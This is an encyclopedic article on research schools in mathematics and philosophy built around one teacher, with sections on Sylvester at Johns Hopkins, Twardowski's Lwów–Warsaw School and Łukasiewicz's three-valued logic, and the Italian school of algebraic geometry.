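# Research schools in mathematics and philosophy formed around one dominant teacher

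## What a research school is and how one forms around a teacher

A research school is a group of researchers, mostly pupils of one leader, who share problems, methods and standards and work in regular contact. In many schools one person, the dominant teacher, picks the problems, supplies the vocabulary for discussing them and sets the standard of good work. The best-known early example is Justus Liebig's chemistry laboratory at the University of Giessen, which opened in 1824. Mathematics and philosophy have had many since, including the circles around Nikolai Luzin in Moscow, Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge and Alexander Grothendieck near Paris. Since about 2000, similar groups have formed around a few founders of alignment theory, the mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

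Scientists have long disagreed about whether such schools are good. Servos (1993), in *Research Schools and Their Histories*, collected nineteenth-century chemists' views of them. Some praised the schools for training the chemists that industry needed and bringing the nation prestige. Others used "school" as an insult for people who were attached to a pet theory without reason. August Kekulé, who studied under Liebig and then three other masters, advised his own students to free themselves from "the spirit of the school".

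### The research seminar

Before the nineteenth century nobody offered formal training in mathematical research. Talent in Europe developed around scientific societies such as the academies of Berlin and Paris, according to *Training Research Mathematicians circa 1900* (Parshall, 2021). Carl Gustav Jacob Jacobi studied at the University of Berlin in the early 1820s, when it still taught only elementary mathematics, and he taught himself the rest from the books of Euler, Lagrange and Laplace. He also attended a philology seminar there, and after moving to the University of Königsberg he copied its format for mathematics. In 1834 he and the physicist Franz Neumann founded the first mathematical-physical seminar in Germany, according to *Assimilation and Profession* (Pulte, 2004).

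A research seminar is a regular meeting in which students present and criticise recent or unfinished work under a teacher. In a lecture course, the professor presents mathematics and the students take notes. In Jacobi's seminar, a student had to master a result from the recent literature, present it, and answer questions from the professor and the other students. Jacobi also gave his students open problems and trained them to work on them. Presenting results helped prepare students for this research, because a student who can defend someone else's new theorem under questioning already has much of the skill needed to prove one.

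Other German universities took up the idea over the following decades. In Berlin, Ernst Kummer and Karl Weierstrass, two of the century's leading mathematicians, started a seminar in 1860. A Mathematics Club followed a year later for talks, discussion, and setting and solving exercises. By the mid-1880s the Berlin programme attracted more than 250 students a year, some of them from Russia and the United States. Merz (1906), a historian of ideas, thought that a research school needed a place to publish its members' original work as well as a lecture room. The Berlin mathematicians could publish in Crelle's Journal.

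A seminar alone does not make a school. Halle had one from 1839 and Leipzig from 1881, and a student could attend either without becoming anyone's disciple. At Königsberg, a school formed around Jacobi, who taught his own research as he produced it. Much of it was on elliptic functions, which grew out of attempts to calculate the arc length of an ellipse. According to a description in MacTutor's *Carl Gustav Jacob Jacobi*, none of his gifted students "could escape his spell". The article lists six mathematicians as members of his school, including Carl Borchardt and Otto Hesse.

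### How historians define a research school

Historians rarely used the expression "research school" before about 1970. It caught on after Morrell (1972), in *The Chemist Breeders*, compared Liebig's laboratory in Giessen with Thomas Thomson's in Glasgow. For the comparison Morrell drew up a model, which he called conjectural, of the conditions under which a laboratory school of the early nineteenth century could do best:

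- The director has a programme of work too large for one person, and a reputation that keeps pace with the ambitions of the school.
- Motivated students keep arriving.
- The field is new or growing, and the school has simple, fast and reliable techniques for exploring it.
- Members can publish easily, best of all in a journal that the director controls.
- The director has the charisma to turn students into disciples.
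- The institution pays enough of the costs that success does not ruin the director.

Morrell thought the techniques perhaps mattered most, because they allowed less than brilliant students to do competent work and publish it. Liebig's students had combustion analysis, which determines the composition of an organic compound from the products of burning it. Such a method could turn a laboratory into what Morrell called a "knowledge factory".

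These conditions help a school flourish, but a group may lack several of them and still be a school. Historians usually use Gerald Geison's 1981 definition, which Servos called canonical in 1993. Geison defined a research school as a small group of mature scientists who pursue a "reasonably coherent programme of research" alongside advanced students in the same institution, with direct and continuous social and intellectual contact.

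A research school must have a coherent programme, which distinguishes it from an ordinary university department. In Paris in the 1890s, Élie Cartan learned analysis from Paul Appell, elliptic functions from Charles Hermite, group theory from Gaston Darboux and function theory from Émile Picard. Cartan's 1894 thesis, which classified the basic building blocks of continuous symmetry (the simple complex Lie algebras), was a major breakthrough. But however good the training, his four professors did not form a school, because their separate subjects did not make up a coherent programme.

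A research school requires direct and continuous contact, which excludes national traditions because they are too large and scattered. People spoke then, as they do now, of German mathematics, but *Episodes in the Berlin-Göttingen Rivalry, 1870–1930* (Rowe, 2018) describes rival centres within the German universities, led by Berlin and Göttingen. The requirement also excludes the "invisible college", a term the historian Derek de Solla Price revived for networks of perhaps a hundred scientists who exchange unpublished papers and meet at conferences, since these scientists may work on different continents even if they share every research question.

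Geison's definition calls for advanced students as well as mature scientists, so a society of peers does not qualify, but it is not always obvious who is a peer. In the early 1800s a group of French savants used to gather at the country house of the chemist Claude-Louis Berthollet at Arcueil, outside Paris. Owen Hannaway argued in a 1969 book review that Berthollet and his associates were master and pupils, although the group looks like a learned society. Morrell and others took the term "research school" from this review.

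The concept of a research school came out of the study of laboratories. In *Defining a Mathematical Research School*, Parshall (2004) applied it to mathematics, using algebra at the University of Chicago from 1892 to 1945 as the case. Mathematicians have no expensive apparatus to keep them in one building, so a seminar has to bring them together, and a shared method or set of axioms has to take the place of a laboratory technique. The Chicago case spans three generations of algebraists, each taught by the one before, so a mathematical school can outlast its first leader.

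R. L. Moore taught topology, the study of the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending, at the University of Texas from 1920 to 1969. Lewis, in *The Beginnings of the R. L. Moore School of Topology*, found that the label "school" came mainly from mathematicians outside Moore's group. Lewis also found the group's boundaries hard to define. Two of Moore's most successful students, Raymond Wilder and Gordon Whyburn, moved into other branches of topology and stayed on friendly terms with Moore, and Lewis could not identify a point at which either of them left the group.

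### Sylvester at Johns Hopkins, 1876–1883

The Johns Hopkins University opened in Baltimore in 1876, chiefly as a graduate school, on what its president took to be the German model. Its first professor of mathematics was James Joseph Sylvester, an Englishman with an international reputation who had never taught research students, because Britain did not train them. Sylvester stayed until December 1883. About fifteen fellows did graduate work under him in those seven years, and eight of them earned doctorates. Parshall (1988) identified the group as the country's first school of mathematical research in *America's First School of Mathematical Research*.

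The group meets Geison's conditions well. It was small, worked in one place, and studied whatever interested Sylvester, which meant topics in algebra and number theory such as determinants, matrices, substitutions and partitions. Sylvester regularly challenged the students to prove statements he had been unable to prove. The seminar and a mathematics club met in a room lined with books and geometrical models. Parshall's 2021 chapter likens the room to a laboratory.

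Partitions are one example of the work. A partition of a whole number is a way of writing it as a sum. The number 4 has five: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. One can draw a partition as rows of dots, one row for each part, and prove theorems by moving the dots. In the eighteenth century Euler found that the infinite product (1−x)(1−x²)(1−x³)… multiplies out to 1 − x − x² + x⁵ + x⁷ − x¹² − x¹⁵ + …, with nearly all the terms cancelling. The coefficient of xⁿ is the number of ways to split n into an even number of unequal parts, minus the number of ways to split it into an odd number of unequal parts. In 1881 Fabian Franklin, one of Sylvester's eight doctors, explained the cancellation with a rule that pairs the even splittings with the odd ones.

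Franklin's rule uses the run, which is the longest row together with the rows directly after it, as long as each is exactly one dot shorter than the one before. If the shortest row has no more dots than the run has rows, the rule removes that row and adds its dots, one each, to the longest rows. Otherwise it takes one dot from every row of the run and makes a new shortest row out of them. Both moves change the number of rows by one, so a splitting with an even number of rows becomes one with an odd number, or the reverse, and applying the rule again restores the original splitting. For n = 6 it pairs 5+1 with 6, and 4+2 with 3+2+1, so the coefficient of x⁶ is zero. The rule fails only for certain splittings in which the shortest row is part of the run. These exist for n = 1, 2, 5, 7, 12, 15 and so on, which are exactly the exponents that remain in Euler's formula.

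When Sylvester left for a chair at Oxford, the group lost the regular contact that had made it a school. Franklin and another of the eight, Thomas Craig, stayed in Baltimore and tried to keep the graduate programme going. Irving Stringham tried and failed to build one at Berkeley. Hopkins had let Christine Ladd into Sylvester's courses as an exception. She had met every requirement for the doctorate by 1882, but the university gave degrees only to men and withheld hers until 1926.

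The *American Journal of Mathematics*, which Sylvester had edited from its launch in 1878, survived. Over its first decade, about a third of the articles came from people with some connection to Hopkins, a third from other Americans and a third from abroad, so it was never just the school's own journal. Graduate training on the Hopkins pattern gradually spread to other American universities. Specialists also still use some of the school's terms, such as "Durfee square", named after Sylvester's student William Durfee, for the largest square of dots that fits into the corner of a partition's diagram.

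### Problems, vocabulary and taste

A teacher can pass on problems, vocabulary and taste, but a pupil need not take all of them. Moore's school in Texas has a clear example of each.

Moore gave students the fifty-two theorems of his 1916 paper on the topology of the plane without the proofs, and forbade them to read the paper. By Theorem 15, which students remembered as the great hurdle, any two points in a connected open region of the plane can be joined by a path that stays inside the region and never crosses itself. Most people would call that obvious, but it is hard to prove from Moore's axioms. The list of theorems was a fair equivalent of Liebig's combustion analysis, because a student who knew calculus could start proving them.

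Outsiders could easily recognize the vocabulary of Moore's students, who kept to his terminology and liked to begin the titles of papers with "Concerning". At Princeton, where topologists had switched to algebraic methods, Solomon Lefschetz called Moore's students the "concerning school".

Taste is a researcher's judgment of which problems are worth working on and which answers are good, and it is harder to identify. In Moore's classes, a proof counted if the student had found it alone, even if somebody else had found it earlier. Anna Mullikin, Moore's third doctoral student, published only one paper. Zygmunt Janiszewski had published a predecessor of its main result years earlier in a Polish journal. Moore acknowledged this in 1924 but still cited Mullikin's work in the 1932 book that laid out the school's subject.

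Students can also acquire taste without a teacher. At Cambridge in the 1890s, private tutors drilled students for an examination in rather antiquated mathematics, and G. H. Hardy said he first learned what mathematics "really meant" from a French textbook, Camille Jordan's *Cours d'analyse*. Servos suspects that masters pass on far less technique than guidance on which problems matter and enthusiasm to persist with them, but he admits that historians have not really established what research schools teach.

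### Four questions

These schools differ so much that they are hard to compare without fixed questions. Four questions are enough: what the members shared, who could check their results, what the school achieved, and how it ended.

The members of a school may share problems, vocabulary, taste or some mixture of these. Which of them they share probably matters a good deal. Members who share only problems can still argue over the answers, but there may be nobody inclined to object once they also agree about what makes an answer good.

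Objections then have to come from outsiders who can test the school's results. Thomson's students in Glasgow spent years on measurements meant to confirm Prout's hypothesis that every element's atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's is about 35.5, which any competent chemist with a good balance could discover without Thomson's help. Publication can help or hinder this kind of testing. Morrell counted a journal under the director's control as an asset, while the sociologist Diana Crane warned in 1972 that a group with its own journal can avoid criticism from referees in other fields. Moore may have had a similar worry. In about 1936 he compiled a list of the papers that cited his work and left out every one by his own students, possibly, Lewis suggests, to show that the school did not depend on its members citing each other.

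The wider field judges a research school's achievement partly by its theorems and partly by the people it trains, and the judgment can be mixed. Moore's students Wilder and Whyburn both became presidents of the American Mathematical Society, but Lefschetz still thought that a book on topology confined to Moore's subject was like a book on zoology confined to the rhinoceros.

Some schools end in stagnation, when the members go on working but their results no longer hold up or no longer matter to others. Others end in dispersal, when death, departure, expulsion, war or closure scatters the members, as Sylvester's move to Oxford did in a mild way. Others succeed so well that their subject merges into the mainstream, and it becomes hard to say who still belongs.

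## Kazimierz Twardowski and the Lwów–Warsaw School of philosophy, 1895–1939

Kazimierz Twardowski became professor of philosophy at the University of Lwów in 1895, aged 29, and taught there for thirty-five years. Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine, then belonged to Austria-Hungary. Twardowski's pupils shared an approach to argument but held different views on many other things, including the nature of truth. Several of them took chairs in Warsaw after 1915, so historians call the group the Lwów–Warsaw School. It is best known for its logic, although Twardowski was not a logician and distrusted some of the ways his pupils used symbols.

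### Franz Brentano and his pupils

Twardowski learned how to run a school, and perhaps what to avoid in running one, from Franz Brentano in Vienna. In 1866, when Brentano qualified as a university teacher at Würzburg, he publicly defended the thesis that the true method of philosophy is that of the natural sciences. Dewalque's *The Rise of the Brentano School* attributes the appeal of this idea to the state of German philosophy after Hegel's death in 1831. The speculative systems were discredited, and philosophers wanted to make their discipline scientific again. Brentano told them to start from experience and take up problems one at a time. He also held that every branch of philosophy, including logic, is rooted in psychology.

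Brentano taught in Vienna from 1874 to 1895, and his students there included Alexius Meinong, Edmund Husserl and Twardowski. He kept revising his views, which they knew mostly from lectures, letters and conversation. Late in life he concluded that only particular things can be the direct objects of thought.

Brentano's pupils quarrelled mainly over a distinction that Twardowski worked out in 1894, between the content of an idea and its object. For example, the ideas of "Mozart's birthplace" and "the town on the site of Roman Juvavum" have different contents but the same object, Salzburg. Meinong went on to build a general theory of objects, including ones that do not exist. Brentano regarded this as a relapse into Platonism. In Prague, Oskar Kraus and Alfred Kastil, who had studied under Brentano's early follower Anton Marty, set out to protect Brentano's views from the "distortions" of his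 students. The school divided into an "orthodox" branch in Prague and "secessionists" around Meinong in Graz.

Brożek, Grądzka and Nowicki (2024), in *Methods and Principles of Philosophical Education in the Lvov-Warsaw School*, write that Brentano could not tolerate dissent, while Twardowski welcomed any clear and well-reasoned criticism. This probably overstates Brentano's intolerance, since Marty rejected his late doctrine about particular things and was still considered one of his most faithful followers. But Brentano's school did have a doctrine that pupils were expected to follow, and Twardowski brought Brentano's method to Lwów without requiring his own pupils to accept that doctrine.

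### Lectures, exercises and the seminar

In 1895 only the universities of Lwów and Kraków taught in Polish. Lwów had no philosophy library or seminar. In September 1896 the Austrian ministry gave Twardowski permission to set up a philosophy seminar, the first in Poland. Under its statute, the seminar was to train students in independent judgement and research and to prepare schoolteachers of philosophy. Jadczak (1989), in *Seminarium filozoficzne Kazimierza Twardowskiego*, reconstructed its rules and numbers, partly from archives.

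Students began with Twardowski's lectures, which took up four hours a week, three for a general audience and one on a special topic. They started at eight in the morning in autumn and winter and at seven in summer. The audience sometimes reached 2,000, and the university had to rent a concert hall. Twardowski prepared his lectures as carefully as if for print, whereas Wittgenstein would later think aloud in front of his Cambridge classes. Students whose main subject was philosophy took an examination on the lectures every semester.

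Students also had to complete a year of preliminary exercises, the proseminar, which met for two hours a week. They read classical texts and handed in a written summary every week. Twardowski corrected every summary himself, and the class discussed some of them aloud. Anyone who missed two meetings without a written excuse had to leave. To enter the seminar, a student needed exemplary attendance and punctuality, all the weekly summaries, good examination results and a satisfactory preliminary essay.

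In 1903/04 the preliminary class had 88 students in the winter semester and 70 in the summer, while the seminar had 18 and 14. In 1924/25, when the university year had three terms, the class shrank from 61 to 49 and then to 19, and the seminar had 34, 33 and 34 members. Most of the selection evidently took place in the preliminary year, though it is unclear from these figures how many students left by choice.

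Twardowski's seminar met on Saturday evenings from six to eight. By Friday each member had to hand in a paper on that week's passage, from an author such as Aristotle, Leibniz, Hume or Kant. They read everything slowly and in the original language. Stefan Swieżawski, who attended in 1927/28, remembered sessions that covered only half a page of Brentano (Kleszcz 2024, *Kazimierz Twardowski on Teaching Philosophy and Philosophical Education*). Members also wrote a longer paper each year on a topic of their choice, and the second of these often became a doctoral thesis.

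In return, each member got a desk in the reading room and a key to it, and could work there from seven in the morning until ten at night. By 1930 the library held about 8,000 volumes, including Twardowski's own books. Twardowski spent eight or nine hours a day at the seminar and kept an hour at noon for consultations. He enforced the rules without exceptions. According to one story, members pleaded with him on behalf of a student he had expelled. Twardowski replied that the student had either failed to understand the rules, and so lacked the intellect for philosophy, or had understood and broken them, and so lacked the character.

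Nearly fifty people earned doctorates under Twardowski, about a third of them women, although Austrian universities had only begun to admit women in 1897. Most descriptions of his teaching come from devoted former pupils, often speaking at memorial events, so their comparisons of him to Socrates may be somewhat exaggerated. But even Czeżowski (2024), in a 1938 tribute translated as *Kazimierz Twardowski as a Teacher*, admits that the school was tough and drove many students to rebel.

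### What Twardowski demanded of a sentence

Twardowski gave his seminar students written instructions for summarizing books as clearly and briefly as possible. Someone who had not read the book had to be able to learn its main views and arguments from the summary. For each chapter and paragraph, students had to find the main idea first, then arrange around it what led up to it, supported it and followed from it.

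In a 1959 speech, Twardowski's pupil Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz condensed the training into three rules. A person should know exactly what he is thinking about, speak so that an attentive listener will think about the same thing, and assert a claim only as firmly as his arguments allow. The speech appeared in English as Ajdukiewicz (2024), in *Extra-Scientific Activity of Kazimierz Twardowski*.

Twardowski's argument for absolute truth is a good example of the method. He held that "It is raining", which is sometimes used to argue that truth is relative, seems true today and false tomorrow only because the sentence is incomplete. Once the speaker adds the place, date and hour, the sentence is either always true or always false.

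Twardowski did not think this method could settle everything. He had his own convictions about the ultimate nature of the world, but kept them out of his teaching because he thought nobody could yet formulate such views responsibly, let alone prove them. He also wanted philosophers to know one of the humanities, one natural science and mathematics in some detail. By his own account, only a few geniuses, such as Aristotle and Leibniz, had come close to this. Still, pupils with some training in another field also had to meet that field's standards.

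### Łukasiewicz's third truth value

Jan Łukasiewicz began as a law student in Lwów and moved to philosophy because of a student discussion circle that Twardowski attended. The members debated whether people have souls and whether they always act selfishly. Łukasiewicz recalled that everyone waited to hear Twardowski's view and believed he could solve any problem. He took his doctorate under Twardowski in 1902. Four years later he gave a study of causation the Latin motto *Arceo psychologiam*, "Reject psychology", which went against both Twardowski and Brentano.

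Łukasiewicz's best-known work began with an old problem about the future. By the principle of bivalence, every sentence is either true or false, including "Jan will be in Warsaw at noon on 1 May next year". Łukasiewicz thought that if this sentence is already true today, nothing can keep Jan away, because his absence would mean it had not been true. If it is already false, nothing can bring him there, so in either case Jan has nothing left to decide. To leave room for free choice, Łukasiewicz gave up bivalence and assigned sentences about an open future a third value, "possible", which he wrote as ½, between 0 for false and 1 for true.

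Łukasiewicz worked out his three-valued logic in the summer of 1917. He announced it in March 1918 in a farewell lecture at Warsaw, where he declared "a spiritual war upon all coercion" that limits human creativity. He presented the details in Lwów in June 1920, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jan Łukasiewicz* (2014).

A third value is useless until one knows how to calculate with it. This is Łukasiewicz's table for "if p then q", with the value of p at the left and the value of q along the top:

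| p \ q | 0 (false) | ½ (possible) | 1 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (false)** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **½ (possible)** | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| **1 (true)** | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The four corners of the table are the same as in classical logic. The other entries follow a rule that Łukasiewicz stated in 1922. The conditional "if p then q" has the value 1 when q is at least as true as p, and otherwise has the value 1 − (p − q). The value of "not p" is 1 − p.

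Łukasiewicz defined "p or q" as "if (if p then q), then q", which is equivalent to "or" in classical logic too. Let p be the sentence about Jan's journey, which has the value ½, as does its negation. Then "if p then not p" is "if ½ then ½", which has the value 1, and "p or not p" is "if 1 then ½", which has the value ½. So "Jan will be there or he will not" has the value ½. A law of logic must have the value 1 whatever values its parts have, so the law of excluded middle, "p or not p", fails. The law of contradiction, "not both p and not p", also fails, but the law "if p then p" still holds.

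Łukasiewicz also wanted a formula for "it is possible that p". In 1921 Alfred Tarski, then about twenty, found that "if not p, then p" works. By the table, its value is 1 when p is true or undecided, and 0 when p is false. In two-valued logic it always has the same value as p, so it cannot distinguish what is possible from what is true.

The three-valued system works mathematically. It is consistent, and Łukasiewicz's student Mordechaj Wajsberg found a set of axioms for it in 1931. But it is less convincing as an account of the future. It gives "Jan will be there and he will not" the value ½, although that sentence is surely false whatever Jan decides. This is unavoidable because the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts, and both parts here have the value ½.

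The argument that led Łukasiewicz to the third value is also weak. The sentence may be true today because of what Jan will freely choose in May, and then its truth does not force him to do anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William of Ockham had considered a third value in the Middle Ages and concluded that one can uphold freedom without giving up bivalence. Łukasiewicz at first hoped to find out which logic correctly describes the physical world, but later he was more inclined to treat logical systems as useful formal devices, with no single true one.

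### Pupils against their teacher

Three-valued logic contradicted Twardowski's teaching about truth. In his view, the sentence about Jan's journey is complete because it includes a place and a date, so it is always true or always false. Łukasiewicz gave it the value ½ until it becomes true or false.

Twardowski's pupils had already argued before the First World War about whether truth is timeless. Tadeusz Kotarbiński held that a statement about the future may gain its truth value only when the event happens. Stanisław Leśniewski wrote against this and persuaded Kotarbiński that truth is timeless. Łukasiewicz then took up the position Kotarbiński had abandoned. Leśniewski had first met Łukasiewicz in 1912, when he turned up on Łukasiewicz's doorstep with the proofs of an article attacking him. Nobody treated any of the three as a heretic, and all of them later became professors in Warsaw.

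Twardowski also had doubts about the new logic. In 1921 he published a warning against "symbolomania" and "pragmatophobia", which Czeżowski explains as the mistake of seeing only symbols and not what they signify. According to Brożek (2022), in *The Lvov-Warsaw School after 1950*, he thought some of his own students suffered from symbolomania. The value ½ is a fair example of the danger, because one can calculate with it without being able to say what it stands for.

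The logicians seem to have accepted Twardowski's standard but disagreed with him about whether their work met it. Jadacki (2017), in *The Lvov-Warsaw School from a Bird's Eye View*, lists attention to the intuitive sense of formulas among the four principles of Warsaw logic, and describes it as a protection against the two faults Twardowski had warned about.

### From Lwów to Warsaw

The University of Warsaw could not teach in Polish under Russian rule. After the German army took the city in 1915, the occupiers reopened the university. It needed professors, and Twardowski had been training them for twenty years. Łukasiewicz took a chair in philosophy that year, and Władysław Tatarkiewicz, Kotarbiński, Leśniewski and the psychologist Władysław Witwicki followed him.

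The topologist Zygmunt Janiszewski had drawn up a programme for Polish mathematics that concentrated on set theory and topology and gave an important place to logic. Warsaw's mathematicians accepted two of Twardowski's students, Leśniewski and Łukasiewicz, as professors in the faculty of mathematics and natural sciences, although both were philosophers with a modest mathematical background. According to the historian Jan Woleński's *Lvov-Warsaw School*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no other country tried this.

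Łukasiewicz and Leśniewski both ran seminars on logic, and Tarski studied with both. He took his doctorate in 1924 and was soon working with his teachers as a colleague. In a textbook preface quoted in *Introduction. The School* (Wybraniec-Skardowska, 2018), Łukasiewicz says he owed most to discussions with Leśniewski, Tarski and, often, their students. The Warsaw logicians did not separate beginners from advanced members.

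Tarski could learn from Leśniewski to distinguish sharply between a language and the language used to talk about it. His definition of truth, published in Polish in 1933, relies on this distinction. For a language that contains the sentence "Snow is white", a good definition must imply that the sentence is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. Tarski showed how to construct such a definition for certain formal languages by working in a richer language, which avoids the paradox created by sentences such as "This sentence is false". He also held that truth is timeless, which put him closer to Twardowski than to Łukasiewicz on that point.

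The Warsaw logicians published most of their work from 1929 onwards. They preferred systems with as few axioms as possible, each with as few symbols as possible. In 1925 Tarski showed that a single axiom is enough for the part of logic that uses only "if … then". Wajsberg and Łukasiewicz kept finding shorter ones. In 1936 Łukasiewicz found an axiom of thirteen letters, written in his own bracket-free notation, and showed that no shorter one was enough. Some people dismissed this work as a sport, and a longer axiom would indeed have produced the same theorems.

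Outsiders could at least check the results, because derivations and tables of values are the same everywhere. The American logician Emil Post discovered many-valued logic independently, a little later than Łukasiewicz. Tarski once complimented Post as the only foreigner who had added anything fundamental to this branch of logic, and Post replied that he was born in Augustów, in Poland.

Outsiders could check the school's philosophy less easily because its two main journals appeared only in Polish. The members chose Polish partly to build up Polish intellectual life. In the 1930s philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap and Willard Van Orman Quine visited, and the school started a journal in German, French and English, but it published only a few issues before the Second World War.

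### Whether a shared method makes a school

The Polish philosopher Wincenty Lutosławski accused Twardowski and his pupils of constantly sharpening knives without ever cutting anything. Ajdukiewicz replied that they did use the knives, to prepare clear concepts for philosophy and other fields, though Tarski's definition of truth is stronger evidence against the accusation.

The objection that a shared method is not enough to unite a school is harder to answer, because almost any philosopher would claim to favour clarity and good arguments. Ajdukiewicz partly accepted this objection. He found it difficult to describe Twardowski as the founder of a philosophical school with theses of its own, and called the group a school of rigorous thinking instead. A historian or a naturalist could belong to it if the training had shaped how they thought. He also considered the analytical philosophy that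 G. E. Moore founded in England very similar, so the two groups cannot be distinguished by method alone.

Woleński agrees that method united the members more than any theory did. The school issued no manifestos about its method, and Woleński (1989) observes in *The conception of philosophy in the Lvov—Warsaw school* that the members mostly explained it in passing, while working on specific problems. But he adds that most of them, and he stresses "most", also shared some general views, including realism about knowledge and a rejection of scepticism. Jadacki lists more common beliefs and says the pupils treated them as hypotheses that they could discard for good reasons. Such beliefs gave the members more in common than a method, but they cannot define the school if a member was free to drop them.

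Brożek relies on descent instead. In her definition, a member must be the founder or a student of another member, and must carry out the school's programme. Members should also consider themselves part of the school, and others should agree, though she allows for more and less typical cases. This seems the stronger reply, because descent separates Twardowski's pupils from Moore's, and the programme separates them from the hundreds who only came to the lectures. It also fits the way the pupils learned the method. A strict reader corrected their summaries every week for a year, and few others who valued clarity had such training.

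Brożek's definition has the drawback that it can cover a very large and scattered group. By 1939 the school had about eighty active scholars, and its members held posts in Lwów, Warsaw, Poznań, Wilno and Kraków. They were too many and too far apart to be a research school in Geison's sense, which is a small group in constant contact at one institution. Twardowski's seminar and the circle of logicians in Warsaw each fit that description. The school as a whole was closer to a lineage, in which teachers pass on a way of working to their pupils. The name "Lvov-Warsaw School" dates only from the 1930s, and Brożek admits that historians now see more unity in the group than its members did.

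### War and the post-war regime

Twardowski died in 1938, and Leśniewski in the spring of 1939. In September 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and the occupiers closed its scientific institutions. Wajsberg, Moses Presburger, Zygmunt Schmierer, and Adolf and Janina Lindenbaum all died in the war, most of them murdered by the Nazis because they were Jewish. Jan Salamucha, a priest and logician, survived two concentration camps but died in the Warsaw Uprising of 1944 while caring for the wounded.

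Tarski travelled to a congress in the United States just before the war, which probably saved his life. German bombs destroyed Łukasiewicz's home and nearly all his books and papers in September 1939. He taught in Warsaw's underground university, as did several other members of the school. In July 1944 he left for Germany because he feared the Red Army, and in 1946 he settled in Dublin.

The Soviet Union annexed Lwów in 1945, and almost all the school's surviving members left the city. From 1949 Poland's communist government campaigned against "bourgeois" philosophy. The philosophers who had stayed in Poland could teach logic, which the authorities considered neutral, or give up teaching in public. Some lost their posts for a time. Izydora Dąmbska, Twardowski's assistant in the late 1920s, lost hers twice and held private seminars for her closest students until the end of her life.

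Historians disagree about whether the school ended in 1939. Woleński holds that individuals preserved the tradition after the war but that the organised school no longer existed. Brożek points out that most of the members survived, that they trained students in new centres such as Toruń and Wrocław, and that the philosophical society Twardowski founded in 1904 still exists. Tarski supervised twenty-two doctorates in logic in the United States. However, Brożek doubts that the members could have felt any continuity around 1950. In the 1980s Woleński put the question to the Warsaw philosopher Marian Przełęcki, who had studied under Twardowski's students and kept to their standards as closely as anyone. Przełęcki did not count himself as a member because he thought the school had ended.

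## The Italian school of algebraic geometry from Castelnuovo and Enriques to Severi

Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi led the Italian geometers who studied algebraic surfaces from the 1890s onwards, and produced a classification of surfaces that mathematicians still use. The school often relied on arguments that only trained geometers could follow, and sometimes even they could not, whereas anyone with patience could check a derivation by the Warsaw logicians line by line. By the 1940s members of the school were also publishing false theorems, and they had no dependable way to tell these from the true ones.

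*Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) dates the school from July 1860, when Luigi Cremona obtained a chair of higher geometry at Bologna, to Severi's death in December 1961. The school had several centres. Enriques learned the geometry of surfaces from Castelnuovo in Rome and then taught in Bologna. Severi studied under Corrado Segre in Turin and became Enriques's assistant in 1902. By 1923 the three leaders, Castelnuovo, Enriques and Severi, were all teaching in Rome.

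### Curves, surfaces and Castelnuovo's criterion

Algebraic geometry studies shapes defined by polynomial equations. An equation in two unknowns, such as x² + y² = 1, gives a curve, and one in three unknowns, such as x² + y² + z² = 1, gives a surface. Geometers usually let the unknowns be complex numbers. Each complex number consists of two real numbers, so a complex surface has four real dimensions, too many to picture directly.

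Geometers count two shapes as equivalent if formulas that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division turn almost every point of one into a point of the other, and back again. For example, x = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²) and y = 2t/(1 + t²) turn a number t into a point of the circle, and t = y/(1 + x) recovers the number, so the circle is equivalent to a straight line. Geometers call such a curve rational, and call a surface rational if it is equivalent to a plane. Classifying surfaces means sorting them into types so that equivalent surfaces have the same type, and finding numbers that determine the type.

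The main number for a curve is its genus, which is the number of holes in the two-dimensional shape formed by the curve's complex points. A curve is rational exactly when its genus is 0. The genus also equals the number of independent expressions f dx that never become infinite on the curve.

The German geometer Max Noether used to say that God had created the curves and the Devil the surfaces. A curve has a single genus, but a surface has two natural counterparts of it. The geometric genus, pg, counts the independent expressions f dx dy that never become infinite. The arithmetic genus, pa, comes from a calculation by Arthur Cayley and is usually easier to compute. The two are equal for the first surfaces geometers studied, which they called regular. For other surfaces pa is smaller, and the difference q = pg − pa is called the irregularity.

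Enriques found a surface that is not rational even though both its genera, pa and pg, are 0. It has degree six and passes twice through each edge of a tetrahedron. Castelnuovo found a criterion for rationality that uses the bigenus, P₂, which is the number of independent expressions f (dx dy)² that never become infinite. A surface is rational if and only if pa = 0 and P₂ = 0. The second condition also makes pg zero, because squaring a nonzero f dx dy that never becomes infinite would give a nonzero f² (dx dy)² that never becomes infinite. Enriques's surface fails the test because its bigenus is 1. With the criterion, a geometer can determine whether a surface is rational by calculating two numbers, without searching for formulas that parametrize it.

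Enriques went on to higher powers of dx dy and found that the twelfth, which gives the number P₁₂, is enough to classify nearly all surfaces. If P₁₂ is 0, the surface is equivalent to a family of straight lines. If P₁₂ is 1, the surface is one of a few well-understood types. If P₁₂ is 2 or more, one further number distinguishes surfaces made up of curves of genus one from the large class of remaining surfaces, called surfaces of general type.

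This classification has survived because later mathematicians proved it again by other methods. Kunihiko Kodaira did so in the 1960s for complex surfaces. Between 1969 and 1976 David Mumford, partly with Enrico Bombieri, extended it to number systems of characteristic p, where adding p copies of 1 gives 0. *Enriques' classification in characteristic p > 0* (2017) then extended Enriques's rule about the number P₁₂ to these systems.

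### How the geometers worked

*Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) quotes Castelnuovo's description of how he and Enriques studied algebraic surfaces. They built a large number of models in their heads and sorted them into two imaginary display cases. One held the regular surfaces, which behaved much like plane curves, and the other held the irregular surfaces, where they found all kinds of exceptions. After long study, they guessed a property that ought to hold for both kinds of surface and tested it on new models. They looked for a proof only if the property passed these tests.

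Enriques sometimes felt no need for a proof. His student Fabio Conforto recalled admitting on a walk that he could not see the truth of a statement the two had failed to prove. Enriques stopped, pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill, and said that to him it was as if Conforto could not see the dog. They put the statement in their book on rational surfaces, and years later Conforto thought it perhaps still lacked a satisfactory proof.

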